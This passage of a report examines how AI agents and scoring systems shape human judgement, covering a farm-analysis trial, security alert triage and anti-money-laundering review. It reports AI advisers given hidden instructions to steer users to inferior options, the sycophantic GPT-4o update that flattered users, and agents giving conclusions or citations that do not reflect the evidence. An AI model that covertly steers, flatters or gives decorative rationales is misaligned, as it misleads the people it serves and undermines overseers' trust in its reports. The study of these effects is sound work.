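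That is a problem for any organisation that treats a written rationale as proof of independent judgement. A forum, such as an auditor, would hear a competent argument for yield per hectare. If the coin had landed the other way, the same analyst would probably have argued just as competently for yield per cost. The rationale is still useful, because the forum can reject a bad argument. It shows that the analyst can defend the choice, but not that they considered the alternative. Unlike Cigna's doctors, these analysts had the evidence, enough time to read it and full authority to refuse, so those conditions alone are not enough to produce an independent view.

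Long before AI agents, professionals were unreliable at reporting what had influenced their judgements. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers changed the asking prices on property listings. The prices swayed the valuations of estate agents, who averaged seven to nine years' experience, as much as those of students. The students admitted this, but the estate agents largely denied it and credited the property's features and their own judgement.

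Users' helpfulness ratings don't reveal steering either, even when it harms them. Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026) describes an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues in which 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Some advisers had a hidden instruction to promote an inferior option. On financial decisions, these advisers shifted preferences towards inferior options by up to 38 percentage points, yet at least 78% of participants called them helpful.

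### Following a good argument is not an error

In the farm trial, Herdağdelen and colleagues instructed the agent to take one side, and it rarely explained why a competent analyst might prefer the other option. An agent without such instructions might present both, in which case the 72 points would overstate its influence. The trial also used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and nearly a third had at most two years' professional experience in analysis. An agricultural economist would probably have firmer opinions about how to measure productivity.

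The researchers registered their analysis plan only after 17 participants had started. Registration is meant to stop researchers from choosing an analysis that makes their results look better, so registering late offers less protection. The delay hardly matters for an effect whose lower limit is 60 points, but it would matter for one close to the threshold for significance, such as the effect on the recommendation.

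A more basic objection is that people should change their minds when they hear a good argument. An analyst who had never thought of measuring yield per cost, and adopts it after hearing a sound case, has learned something. A respected colleague might have had the same effect, but the trial did not include one for comparison. Herdağdelen and colleagues leave open whether participants were persuaded or simply went along. However, an analyst who weighed both options would sometimes find a better case for the one the agent did not support. The analysts in the trial mostly heard the case for only one option, which was chosen at random.

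The agent may also have prevented mistakes. Of 61 recruits, 11 worked without AI, and reviewers found serious flaws in the methods or code of six of their analyses (55%), compared with three of the 50 done with the agent (6%). If the agent made no difference and the groups were otherwise alike, a gap this large would occur by chance only about once in 1,800 trials. The median time was also shorter with the agent, at 65 minutes rather than 90. But the 11 chose to work without AI, so the groups may have differed in other ways. People who avoid coding agents may have weaker programming skills or older habits. The sample of 11 is also so small that the underlying rate of flaws among people working without AI could be anywhere from about 23% to 83%.

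In *Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026), 20 professionals used the same agent on a data-science test that a large American company gives to job applicants. Those who delegated more completed more of the test but were also more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often gave up some progress to break the task into parts and examine the agent's work. An agent can help people avoid errors on average even if those who delegate most make more errors than those who check. Banning agents or letting them work unexamined would therefore be a poor response to the farm trial.

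### One model, many analysts

Colleagues who give advice have different preferences, so their influence partly cancels out across a profession, but copies of one model may share the same preferences. When Herdağdelen and colleagues ran the agent on the farm task without assigning it a side, it made the same five choices in 91% of runs, according to Cornelißen. Each choice had two options, so random picks would produce any particular set of five about 3% of the time.

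If analysts working alone split evenly on each of the four analytical choices, two of them would make the same four choices about 6% of the time. If both used an agent with the same preferences and followed it as often as the trial's participants did, they would match about 33% of the time. According to IT之家, the researchers warned that a shared model could create a false consensus. This matters because readers normally take agreement between separate analyses as a sign that the result is sound. Approval by two reviewers is likewise a weaker check than it appears if both consulted the same agent.

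*Coding agents in the social sciences* (Anthropic, 2026) surveyed 1,260 quantitative social scientists in early 2026. Only 20% regularly used a coding agent, and 86% of those used Claude Code. The respondents had volunteered for a study offering free access to Claude, which may have inflated both figures.

*AI Coding Agents in Social Science* (Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues, 2026) gives evidence that agents vary more than the 91% suggests. The study used data that 73 research teams had already analysed to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policy. Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex each carried out the whole analysis 20 times with no human involved. Claude Code tried about 53 statistical models per run, Codex about 18 and a sample of human teams about 16. Codex's methods were as varied as the human teams', and Claude Code's were more varied. Both agents' estimates were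 mostly close to the humans'.

The agents' analyses were still uniform in some ways. Codex used the same basic form of regression in 95% of its runs. When combining several survey questions into one scale, both agents departed from human practice in the same direction, apparently because they drew on a more uniform set of questions. *A Comparison of Agentic AI Systems and Human Economists*, whose abstract Society Speaks (2026) reposted, found that agents and economists reached similar median estimates but that extreme results were more common among the economists. This difference could mean that the agents made fewer blunders or that they had fewer original ideas.

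The variety that Alizadeh and colleagues found is consistent with the 91%, because an agent can try 53 models in a single run and still present the same kind of main finding in every run. Their task was also far more open-ended than the farm task, and it used an earlier Claude model. An organisation worried about sameness should therefore look at which analysis the agent recommends, as well as how many it tries.

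Alizadeh and colleagues found a different weakness in how agents draw conclusions. When they told Claude Code to look for results that supported the hypothesis, it declared the hypothesis supported in 90% of runs, up from 10%, although the estimates hardly changed. A reviewer who checked only the estimates would have missed this. One protection is to decide before the analysis which results would count as support. The farm board's threshold was such a rule, which may be why the agent influenced the recommendation less directly than it influenced the four choices before it.

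### Asking first, arguing both sides and running every version

Herdağdelen and colleagues suggest that agents could ask for the analyst's view before giving their own, or present the strongest argument for each option. The trial tested neither, but the 38 cases in which analysts spoke first give some indication of how much asking might help. An analyst who keeps their view 94% of the time when the agent agrees, and abandons it 60% of the time when the agent disagrees, would still end up on the agent's side in 77% of decisions, compared with 86% overall. Asking may help less than this, because people who volunteer an opinion probably hold it more firmly than people who are asked for one.

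Asking analysts for their view first would be more useful for the record. Like the first answers in the heart-sound experiment, a stored initial view lets a supervisor see when an analyst changed their mind and ask why. But analysts could meet the requirement by entering the first thing that came to mind, so an organisation would have to reserve it for choices that could alter the result.

Participants mostly heard one side, so presenting both would fill that gap and give those with no opinion something to choose between. But the agent would write both arguments, and it could make one more persuasive without anyone intending it, much as fluent explanations swayed people judging skin lesions. An organisation could test for this by randomly varying which side comes first and which is longer. If presenting both sides worked, order and length would make little difference to what analysts chose.

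In *AI advice and expert judgment*, the bioinformatics writer Turner (2026) proposes a standing instruction that makes the agent identify each judgement call and explain why a competent analyst might choose differently. Turner would also want to be able to say, before signing, how the conclusion might change under the alternatives. An agent makes this easy to check. Four choices with two options each give 16 versions of the farm analysis, and Claude Code could run them all. If all 16 clear the board's threshold, the agent's choices hardly matter. If only eight do, the board should be told and should decide whether it cares more about land or money, which was always its decision because it had left productivity undefined. However, the 16 versions cover only the choices somebody has identified, and real analyses contain many more (Alizadeh and colleagues compared models on 174).

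The record could also include what the agent did. Ai2's *Where scientists draw the line on AI agents*, based on interviews with 17 scientists, argues that people who delegate an analysis need to know which methods and files the agent used and whether they can reproduce the results. *Inference after coding agents* (2026) points out that an agent's selection of analyses can be replayed, unlike a person's. If an organisation stores the data, instructions, model version and settings, an auditor can run the agent again several times without the analyst and see which options it tends to choose. The auditor could then ask the analyst about the choices that match the signed analysis, though a match would not prove that the analyst deferred to the agent. This method stops working once the vendor withdraws that version of the model.

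Seeded cases need a known right answer, so they can't measure deference on judgement calls. A company could instead give its analysts a past project, randomly vary which options the agent favours, and calculate the same difference as Herdağdelen and colleagues did. It should do this in exercises, because randomly steering live decisions would be hard to justify to the people affected. It would also need many analysts or exercises, since with 50 people making four choices each, the confidence interval for the main effect was still 23 points wide.

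## Security alerts: what happens when analysts' decisions train the system

In the farm trial, an AI agent influenced analysts' decisions, but many organisations also use analysts' decisions to adjust an AI system. One analyst's choice may then decide what happens to later alerts that no analyst sees. Turcotte, Labrèche and Paquette (2025), in *Automated Alert Classification and Triage (AACT)*, describe how this works at Sophos, a company that watches other organisations' networks for attacks.

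Sophos's analysts work through a list of alerts. If one looks like a real threat, they add it to an investigation, which goes to the customer with suggested remedies. AACT, a statistical model rather than a language model, predicts whether analysts would investigate a new alert. If the predicted likelihood is low enough, AACT closes the alert before analysts see it.

### How AACT works

AACT handles each alert in six steps.

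1. Sort the alert into a category, such as impossible traveller, using its title and the rule that raised it. Six months of data contained about 4,000 categories.
2. Look up what analysts recently did with alerts in the same category, and with alerts about the same account or machine.
3. Add other facts, such as how many accounts and machines the alert involves and how long ago the customer last had one like it.
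4. Combine all this into a score for how likely analysts are to investigate.
5. Close the alert if the score is below a threshold. Otherwise, rank it and show it to an analyst, along with the score and the main reasons for it.
6. Add the analyst's action to the counts used in step 2, within five minutes.

The most influential inputs are the investigation rates from step 2. For a category c and a period of time, the rate is

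rate(c) = alerts in c that analysts investigated / alerts in c that analysts dealt with

If analysts dealt with 40 impossible traveller alerts at one customer in the past 30 days and investigated two, the rate is 5%. AACT calculates these rates for the past day, week and month, for the individual customer and across all customers. It also uses the highest rate for any account or machine in the alert, so one account with a high recent rate is enough to raise the score.

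AACT's counts therefore change within minutes, but the model that weighs them changes only when engineers retrain it. If an analyst investigates a suspicious login, the next alert about that account almost immediately becomes more likely to reach a colleague. A mistaken closure affects later alerts just as quickly.

In six months of live use, AACT processed about 3.1 million alerts and closed 61% of them. Turcotte and colleagues report a false-negative rate of 1.36%.

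### How Sophos counted missed alerts

A false negative is an alert that deserved investigation but that AACT would have closed. To estimate the false-negative rate, Sophos sent analysts a sample of the alerts that AACT would otherwise have closed, with every category equally represented.

In the paper's other tests, the false-negative rate is the share of alerts deserving investigation that the system closed. If it means the same here, and about 13% of alerts deserved investigation, as in the data used to build the model, AACT would have wrongly closed about 6,000 alerts in six months, or around 220 a week. Turcotte and colleagues give a figure of less than one a week for each customer.

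A wrongly closed alert doesn't necessarily mean a missed attack. In all but two cases, the same security event also produced other alerts that AACT handled correctly. Both exceptions resulted from alerts that analysts had mislabelled.

The measure compares AACT with analysts' judgements, not with what attackers did. If AACT closes an alert and the analyst checking the sample also dismisses it, the closure counts as correct even if an attacker caused the alert. Analysts normally see AACT's score, and if they also see it on the sampled alerts, it may influence the labels used to test AACT.

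Two of the three researchers work for Sophos, which has an interest in a good result. But evidence from live use is rare. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (Ndichu, Ban and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 87 core studies of such systems and found that only a small subset had evidence from real operations. Turcotte and colleagues point out that human analysts make more labelling mistakes as the number of alerts grows, so the alternative to AACT would have errors too.

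### Where feedback can go

AACT mainly uses one kind of feedback, the action an analyst takes on an alert. Other systems can collect several kinds and use them in different ways.

| Feedback | Example | Where it can go |
|---|---|---|
| Disposition | The analyst closes an alert | Case record, memory, suppression rule, threshold, retraining |
| Override | The analyst escalates an alert that the AI recommended closing | Case record, memory, threshold, retraining |
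| Reason code | The analyst selects "known company server" from a list | Case record, memory, suppression rule, retraining |
| Correction | Someone relabels a closed alert as an attack | Case record, memory, suppression rule, retraining |
| Rating | The analyst gives the AI's explanation a thumbs-up | Memory, retraining |

Each destination can change something without anyone noticing.

- The case record. Storing a decision doesn't change the system, but later readers may take "benign" to mean that somebody checked.
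- The AI's context or memory. If a language model reads past closures alongside a new alert, one analyst's decision can affect the recommendations that colleagues receive. The model itself stays the same, so its version number gives no sign of the change. AACT's counts have a similar effect.
- A suppression rule. Alerts that match a pattern stop appearing, so analysts can't notice if the pattern later becomes dangerous.
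- A threshold. If a manager raises the threshold for closing alerts because one category produces too many false alarms, the system may also close more alerts in categories that nobody complained about.
- Retraining. The new model may treat any alert differently, including kinds on which analysts gave no feedback.

Ndichu and colleagues list blanket suppression of alerts among the ways overloaded analysts cope, and warn that it creates blind spots. In *Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response*, Canale (2026) simulated a large technology company, including software that learned which rules fired on harmless activity and then suppressed them for the accounts or machines involved. Systems with tuned rules lost two thirds of their ability to find attacks when they faced attack types that Canale had added after the tuning. Other parts of the tuning may also have contributed to the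 loss.

Banks require independent testing and approval of changes to their models. An organisation that does this only for new model versions would miss changes to memory, suppression rules and thresholds.

### Closed alerts recorded as harmless

Sophos immediately labels an alert benign if analysts don't add it to an investigation. This creates what statisticians call a selective labels problem, in which an organisation learns the truth only about the cases it chose to examine.

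In the example of 1,000 alerts a day, the assistant recommends closing 900, including two genuine attacks. If the analyst approves every closure without reading the alerts, the record will wrongly show those two attacks as harmless. Recall is the share of genuine attacks that the assistant flags.

| | According to the record | In reality |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks among the 100 escalated alerts | 18 | 18 |
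| Attacks among the 900 closed alerts | 0 | 2 |
| Recall | 18 of 18 (100%) | 18 of 20 (90%) |

If the company retrains the assistant on this record, the training data will label the two missed attacks as harmless. A better assistant that flagged all 20 attacks would also look worse. Its recorded recall would still be 100%, but the two extra alerts would count as false alarms. A manager comparing the two assistants on past data would therefore choose the one that misses attacks.

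AACT has some protection against this. Sophos doesn't train the model on alerts that AACT closed, so the model doesn't learn directly from its own output. The sampled alerts also provide human decisions on the kinds of alerts AACT usually closes. But neither measure corrects a hasty closure by an analyst.

When a category is new to a customer, analysts have made no decisions about it, and AACT sets its investigation rate for that customer to zero. An old category that analysts always close has the same rate, so in this respect the software also treats missing information as reassuring. Other inputs, such as the rate across all customers, may make up for this. Turcotte and colleagues suggest that starting from a prior estimate would be more principled.

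### Labels that repeat the AI's advice

Analyst feedback can also be circular. If analysts see the AI's recommendation before they decide, their labels partly repeat it, and the organisation then uses those labels to judge or retrain the AI.

Suppose an analyst simply adopts the recommendation in a share r of cases and judges the rest independently. If independent judgements match the AI's a share q of the time, then

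recorded agreement = r + (1 − r) × q

With r at 50% and q at 80%, recorded agreement is 90%. A company that treated the analysts' decisions as correct would conclude that the AI was right 90% of the time, although unaided analysts would agree with it only 80% of the time.

Circular labels can also stop an AI from learning that it is wrong. For example, an assistant might always recommend closing alerts for one type of attack. Analysts working alone would mistakenly close 20% of these alerts, so most of their labels would be right, and a model trained on them could learn to escalate this type. If analysts instead adopt the recommendation half the time, they will close 50% of the alerts on the assistant's advice and another 10% by their own mistake. That makes 60% of the labels wrong, and a model that learns the most common answer will keep recommending that analysts close these alerts.

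Excluding AACT's own closures from training doesn't prevent this, because the score may have influenced analysts' decisions on the remaining alerts. Similarly, if a hospital had stored only the final answers from the heart-sound experiment, it would have recorded many of the AI's mistakes as the doctors' own judgements.

### Approval and correctness

Ratings are easier to collect than corrections, but people can like an answer that is wrong or harmful. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a late April 2025 update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions.

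OpenAI trains its models partly by scoring their responses and adjusting the models to produce more responses like those that score well. The scores combine several reward signals. This update added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. OpenAI had also seen the model's memory of a user make sycophancy worse in some cases.

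Before the release, some expert testers had said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off. But a small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, and formal tests generally looked good. OpenAI released the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call", and began withdrawing it within days. In an earlier post, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

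Anthropic found a similar pattern in ratings of its Claude models. Researchers looked for conversations in which the AI could distort a person's beliefs, values or actions, for instance by confirming without question that someone's partner was manipulative. Users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential for such distortion. Approval fell below average when there were signs that users had acted against their own values or adopted value judgements that weren't really theirs. But users who had adopted false beliefs and seemed to act on them still rated their conversations favourably.

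People who choose to rate a conversation may not be typical users. The classifications also came from a Claude model. *Who's in Charge?* (2026), the paper behind the research, reports that more than 95% of them were within one level of a human's on a four-level scale. That test is lenient because it would accept a mild case classified as moderate.

Whatever security analysts use AI for, they may rate its output before they know whether it was right. For example, an analyst may give a thumbs-up to a clear rationale for closing an alert and learn only months later that the alert was for a real attack. If the company rewards the model for such ratings, its rationales may become more persuasive without becoming more accurate.

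### Four ways to improve the labels

An organisation can avoid circular labels by having analysts label some alerts without seeing the AI's score or recommendation. In the example where the assistant always closes one type of attack, this would reduce the share of wrong labels from 60% to 20%. Sophos could do this with the alerts it already samples. If a team reviewed 90 of its 900 daily closures this way and recognised every attack, it would find about ten missed attacks in 50 working days. It could then estimate recall at 90%, with an uncertainty range of about 83% to 95%. But hiding the recommendation doesn't help with attacks that analysts fail to recognise on their own.

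Agreement between experts can also help identify reliable labels. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues have proposed using it to fill in missing outcomes, by treating a case as settled if experts would consistently decide it the same way. Turcotte and colleagues similarly suggest that AACT would give more weight to a category's history if several analysts had labelled it, and to labels from experienced analysts.

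As with the two-person check on face matches, agreement among analysts is more reliable when they judge independently. If three analysts each mislabel 20% of alerts independently, all three will agree on 52% of them and be wrong in only 1.5% of those cases. But for attacks that the assistant always recommends closing, if each analyst adopts its advice half the time and otherwise still mislabels 20%, each will be wrong 60% of the time. When all three agree, they will be wrong 77% of the time. Agreement among analysts who closed a category without reading the alerts would be equally misleading.

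Later outcomes can correct labels that everyone got wrong. At Sophos, customers report most mislabelled alerts, and the company usually corrects them before it next trains the model. Until then, AACT's live counts may use the wrong label. The counts go back only 30 days, so if an investigator discovers a theft after four months, correcting the record would come too late to affect them.

The correction could still affect retraining, but one alert among hundreds of thousands would make little difference unless engineers gave it extra weight. If they gave it too much, the model might start escalating every alert that resembled it. Retraining on outcomes also corrects only the mistakes that somebody discovers. Anthropic's finding about false beliefs suggests that some mistakes may go unreported, because people who don't realise they were misled can't report it.

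Structured reason codes could deal with selective labels more directly. Instead of marking an alert "benign", the analyst would choose between "examined and harmless", "duplicate" and "closed without examination". Ndichu and colleagues likewise distinguish an alert's true label from the analyst's label, and allow for alerts that nobody has decided on. In the 1,000-alert example, the record would then show recall as unknown, which is more accurate than 100%.

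The codes are reliable only if analysts choose them carefully. A busy analyst may always pick the first option, and if the AI fills in the code, the system is again being trained on its own output. An organisation could test the codes by checking whether analysts who chose "examined and harmless" had opened the evidence, and whether a second analyst who couldn't see the first code chose the same one.

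### Careful labels also age

Even a careful, independent label records what one person thought at one time. In *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) asked 63 researchers at Duke University to rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart, to test how stable expert judgements are. Each round included six AI-generated ideas and one human-written idea that appeared both times.

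The researchers' ratings of the repeated idea were only moderately consistent, with a reliability of 0.59, where 1 is perfect. One person's rating would have to change by about 4.4 points out of ten before we could be confident that the change wasn't just ordinary inconsistency. The average rating rose by 0.44 points, which could be due to chance.

Between the rounds, Zhang and colleagues adjusted an AI evaluator to match the first ratings, then used it to choose ideas for the second round. The new ideas scored 0.29 points higher than the first ones, but the unchanged idea had gained even more. After the researchers corrected for this, the estimated change was −0.16 points, with a confidence interval from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest improvement remains possible. The experiment is better evidence that experts are inconsistent than that their standards drift in a particular direction.

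Whether an alert is an attack is a matter of fact, unlike the quality of a research idea. But AACT predicts whether analysts will investigate an alert, and that can change with the workload, the customer's wishes and the latest threats. Its short time windows let it adapt quickly to changes, including changes for the worse. If analysts close alerts hastily during a busy week, investigation rates fall, and AACT may close more alerts the week after.

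Zhang and colleagues recommend repeating some unchanged items in every round of ratings. A security team could do the same by occasionally returning old alerts to the queue. If analysts now close alerts they used to investigate, the team should find out why before it retrains the system on their recent decisions.

### How often language models close real attacks

Language models can search the logs for evidence about an alert, so they don't have to depend on analysts' past decisions. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues, 2026) tested language-model agents on 1,247 alerts from a recorded four-day attack scenario, 225 of them part of the attack. The agents wrongly closed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts, depending on which of five common designs they used.

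The agents often treated a lack of evidence as a sign of safety. When their searches found no records, four of the five approaches closed at least 88% of the attack alerts. Asking an agent to review its own work introduced more errors than it fixed. One approach corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong, and another corrected 25 but changed 132 to wrong.

Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges between them. The system requires stronger evidence to close an alert than to escalate it. It missed only 3.1% of the attack alerts while sending 18.4% of all alerts to analysts.

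However, the test was easier than these figures suggest. Two detection rules about web server errors produced 220 of the 225 attack alerts and none of the harmless ones, so escalating everything from those two rules would have caught 97.8% of the attack alerts with no false alarms, slightly better than the new system. On a real network, broken links and ordinary mistakes can also cause such errors. Nearly all the attack alerts came from scans for weaknesses, so wrongly closing one didn't necessarily mean missing a break-in.

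Turcotte and colleagues tested AACT on a different sample of alerts from the same public collection. AACT missed 9.0% of the attack alerts, while simply ranking categories by how often they had been malicious missed 12.4% and closed the same share of alerts. However, AACT received the correct label for every alert within 16 minutes, as if analysts never made mistakes. Past decisions can guide the system well when the labels are right, but the test didn't measure how well AACT copes with wrong ones.

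*CT0* (2026) reports a worse result on the same collection. A security model ranked groups of alerts to select about a quarter of the groups for analysts to review. Its selection included only 6.0% of the groups linked to attacks, compared with 42.4% when the groups were ranked by number of alerts. Choosing at random would have included about 26%. The model had little information beyond the type of alert and the approximate number of alerts, so the result is weak evidence about models that can search the logs.

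In Canale's simulation, a language model removed 90% of the false alarms it was given, but also between 31% and 44% of the attacks. Further training didn't reliably help. A small model trained on labelled examples wrongly closed 36% of the alerts from attack types it had not been trained on. After reinforcement learning, which rewarded it for answers that software could check, it closed between 43% and 86% of them across six runs. Wrong labels can't easily explain the increase, because the simulation contained the right answers. The method of retraining mattered, since a second round of training on labelled examples reduced the figure to 13%.

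Fixed limits on the model worked better. Canale sent high-risk alerts straight to analysts and let the model close others only when its confidence was very high. In three simulations, 80% of the attacks the system detected went to analysts regardless of the model's output, and the model closed none of the 25 it was allowed to decide. In three new simulations, it closed four attacks. The complete system, including the detection software, found 61% of all attacks in the first three simulations and 57% in the new ones. It found only 17% of attacks when their type had been left out of the tuning.

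### Who answers for an automatic closure

The security staff Thurner and colleagues interviewed had no settled answer to this question. One security chief asked whether the analyst, the manager, the security chief or the vendor would be responsible for a language model's mistake. Customers whose data criminals had encrypted, the chief added, "won't care about fancy tech. They want accountability."

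A manager at another company worried that analysts would gradually stop making decisions without realising it, first skipping one review because the model works well and skipping is easier, then skipping more. A few participants admitted that they didn't always check a model's output. Participants said that analysts feel less personally accountable when they share decisions with an AI. Most wanted a person to verify the output before it took effect, and a majority wanted models to err on the side of false alarms.

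AACT doesn't have a person verify each closure, so nobody approved most of the 1.9 million. The analysts whose past decisions lowered an alert's score had judged other alerts, and may not have known how their decisions would affect this one. Whoever set the threshold knew that some closures would be wrong. Turcotte and colleagues say that subject matter experts considered the error rate acceptable. If Sophos named the person who set the threshold, customers and auditors could question them about it and the evidence behind it.

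A customer may also ask why the system closed a particular alert. AACT's counts change within minutes, so the system might score the same alert differently by then. To explain the closure, the company would need a record of the score, the counts behind it, the threshold and the model version at the time.

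## Bank alerts: who answers for them and how changes are controlled

A security company such as Sophos can largely decide who answers for a wrongly closed alert. Banks have less freedom, because the law requires them to report suspected money laundering and supervisors inspect how they handle alerts.

### From alert to report

Money laundering means disguising criminal proceeds as legitimate income. Banks look for it with software that flags unusual transactions. Alerts can also come from employees, law enforcement inquiries and other referrals, according to the FFIEC's *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, part of the manual for American bank examiners.

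Suppose a café deposits $9,500 in cash at an American bank on five days in a row. Banks must report cash transactions that total more than $10,000 in a day, and criminals sometimes split their deposits to stay below that limit, which is itself illegal. The bank's software raises an alert, but the café may simply take in about $9,500 in cash a day.

An analyst can close the alert or escalate it so that the bank files a suspicious activity report. FinCEN (2025), the US Treasury bureau that receives these reports, said in joint guidance with banking regulators that deposits near the limit don't require a report by themselves. The bank has to file only if it knows, suspects or has reason to suspect that the customer is evading the rules, or has other grounds for suspicion. The analyst might therefore compare the deposits with the café's card payments and its cash takings in earlier months. The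 bank generally has 30 days to file after first detecting the relevant facts, or up to 60 if it can't identify a suspect.

The test is suspicion, not guilt, so a second analyst can judge whether a closure was reasonable even if the bank never finds out whether the café's owner was a criminal.

American and European rules differ on what a bank must write down when it doesn't file a report. FinCEN does not require banks to document the decision, and considers a short statement enough in most cases for those that do. Under older instructions in the FFIEC manual, examiners check that banks have procedures for documenting it. The European Union's stricter Regulation 2024/1624, which applies to banks from 10 July 2027, requires them to record what they considered when assessing a suspicion and what they concluded, whether or not they file a report. They must generally keep this record for five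 years after the customer relationship ends.

The American approach leaves analysts more time for cases that could help the police. But a bank that records nothing when it closes an alert can't show an auditor that anyone looked at the alerts it closed by mistake.

### Analyst, compliance officer, manager and bank

The EU regulation places the duty to report on the bank and, where applicable, its directors and employees. Several people may therefore have to answer for different parts of the same missed report.

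| Who | Role | What a supervisor could ask |
|---|---|---|
| Analyst | Examines the alert and recommends or signs a disposition | Which evidence supported the closure? |
| Compliance officer | Sends reports to the national financial intelligence unit | Why did this suspicion not lead to a report? |
| Responsible member of the management body | Oversees compliance across the bank | Who accepted the error rate, and were there enough staff? |
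| Bank | Has the legal duty to detect and report | Did the process work as a whole? |

American examiners already ask the question about staff. The FFIEC manual tells them to verify that a bank has enough experienced people to review its alerts, and warns against setting the number of alerts solely to suit the existing staff. A manager who raised the alert threshold because the team was overworked would have to justify that choice.

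The EU regulation protects employees from retaliation for their part in reporting, which supports their authority to disagree with an AI or a manager. It also protects people who report in good faith from liability, even if no crime took place. Wrongly closing a case has no such protection, so an analyst worried about blame has a reason to escalate doubtful ones. This may catch more launderers, but it can also make useful reports harder to find among those filed to avoid blame.

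Customers can't correct these mistakes, because the bank must not tell them that it has assessed or reported them. So supervisors and auditors have to ask the questions that a customer might have asked.

### A language model that must cite its evidence

*Explainable AML Triage with LLMs* (Torres, Cheng and Hu, 2026) describes a system designed to help with both the decision and the record. It handles an alert in four steps.

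1. Retrieve a small bundle of evidence, such as the bank's policies, the customer's profile, the transactions and similar past cases. Each item has its own identifier.
2. Have a language model recommend dismissing, monitoring or escalating the alert. Every paragraph of its rationale must cite at least one item, and it must list contradicting or missing evidence separately.
3. Check that the cited items exist and that amounts and dates match them. If they don't, the model tries again.
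4. Test the stated reasons by changing a fact or removing a piece of evidence and running the model again.

The last step is a counterfactual check. If the language model recommends escalating the café's alert because the deposits are just under $10,000, the software might remove that pattern from the data. A separate set of rules or a scoring model determines whether the change should affect the risk. If it should, but the language model's recommendation and reasons stay the same, the pattern probably didn't drive the recommendation.

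The software can also remove the deposit history from the bundle. The model should then stop citing it and adjust its reasoning. This test is meant to expose what Torres and colleagues call "decorative citations", which look like support but don't affect the decision.

The table converts the published results into the number of alerts each system would escalate for every 100 suspicious ones.

| System | Suspicious alerts escalated | Harmless alerts escalated |
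|---|---|---|
| Fixed rules | 78 | About 355 |
| Statistical model of transaction networks | 71 | About 83 |
| Language model alone | 60 | About 134 |
| Language model with retrieved evidence | 73 | About 76 |
| The same with counterfactual checks | 75 | About 67 |

The complete system produced less than a fifth as many false alarms as the fixed rules, but it missed 25 of every 100 suspicious alerts, three more than the rules did. Retrieving evidence accounted for most of its improvement over the language model alone.

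The names and figures in the rationales matched the cited evidence in 88% of sentences, up from 54% for the language model alone. This measure would not detect a wrong conclusion drawn from correctly cited amounts.

When the researchers removed an important piece of evidence, the complete system responded properly 76% of the time, compared with 57% without counterfactual checks. Some improvement was expected, because the checks select for much the same behaviour that the test measures. The remaining failures are also hard to interpret, because other evidence may support the same recommendation. For example, if the café had also sent money to a known criminal, removing the deposits should not change the recommendation.

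Torres and colleagues did not test the system with human investigators. They used synthetic data, including a main collection of 20,000 alerts modelled on a bank's confidential records. The results therefore can't show whether analysts would catch more wrong recommendations with this system, or whether a well-referenced rationale would persuade them not to check.

The researchers recommend testing such a system on a bank's past alerts before using it with human approval. To save money, they also suggest reserving the full process for the riskiest or most ambiguous alerts. But if a cheaper model wrongly rated an alert as safe, there would be no cited rationale for anyone to examine.

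### Article 76 and the limits of human intervention

Article 76 of the European Union's regulation allows banks to make decisions with AI or other automated processes on three conditions. The systems may use only data the bank obtained through its customer checks. Certain decisions need "meaningful human intervention" to ensure they are accurate and appropriate. The customer can obtain an explanation and challenge the decision, except in relation to a suspicious activity report.

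A human must intervene in decisions to accept, refuse or keep a customer, to carry out or refuse a one-off transaction, and to make the checks on a customer stricter or looser. A bank that dropped the café as a customer would therefore need meaningful human involvement, but on the wording of Article 76, software could close the alert alone, because closing an alert is not one of the listed decisions. The bank would still have its general duty to assess suspicious activity and would have to answer for a missed report.

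The exception for reports prevents a launderer from learning about an investigation by asking for an explanation, but it may leave an innocent customer with little to challenge. If the bank closes the café's account after reporting it, the bank must try to explain the closure without revealing the report.

The limit on data could also affect analyst feedback. An analyst's earlier decision to close an alert is the bank's own judgement, so it may not count as data obtained through customer checks. A bank that feeds past analyst decisions into its AI would need legal advice.

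The regulation also covers information that banks share with each other. They may pass on AI output only if the process had adequate human oversight, and they must assess what they receive before acting on it. Otherwise, one bank's false alarm could lead several others to reject the same customer.

### What replaced SR 11-7

From 2011, the main American guidance on controlling bank models was a Federal Reserve letter called SR 11-7. On 17 April 2026, the Federal Reserve and two other banking agencies replaced it with *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued as SR 26-2. The new letter also replaced a 2021 statement on models for detecting money laundering.

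Like its predecessor, SR 26-2 calls for "effective challenge", meaning that people with enough expertise, independence and influence should question a model and be able to get it changed. Banks should generally test a model before its first use, compare its output with real outcomes, and keep monitoring it. If they urgently need to use a model before testing is complete, they should explain its limitations to the people concerned and consider restricting its use or monitoring it more closely.

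The guidance is not binding, and supervisors won't criticise a bank merely for departing from it. They can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or breaks the law. The agencies expect the guidance to be most relevant to banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

SR 26-2 also excludes generative AI (such as language models) and AI agents, because they are "novel and rapidly evolving". It excludes simple fixed rules too. In one alert system, analyst feedback can change the statistical model that scores the café's deposits, the language model that recommends closing the alert, and a simple rule that stops similar alerts from appearing, but SR 26-2 could therefore cover only the statistical model.

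The agencies expect banks themselves to choose suitable controls for the excluded systems. According to the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), a bulletin from the regulator of national banks, the agencies also planned to ask for information on how banks use AI, including generative AI and agents. A bank that applied its model controls only where the guidance required them would have the fewest checks on some of its newest systems.

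### Regulators' doubts about human review

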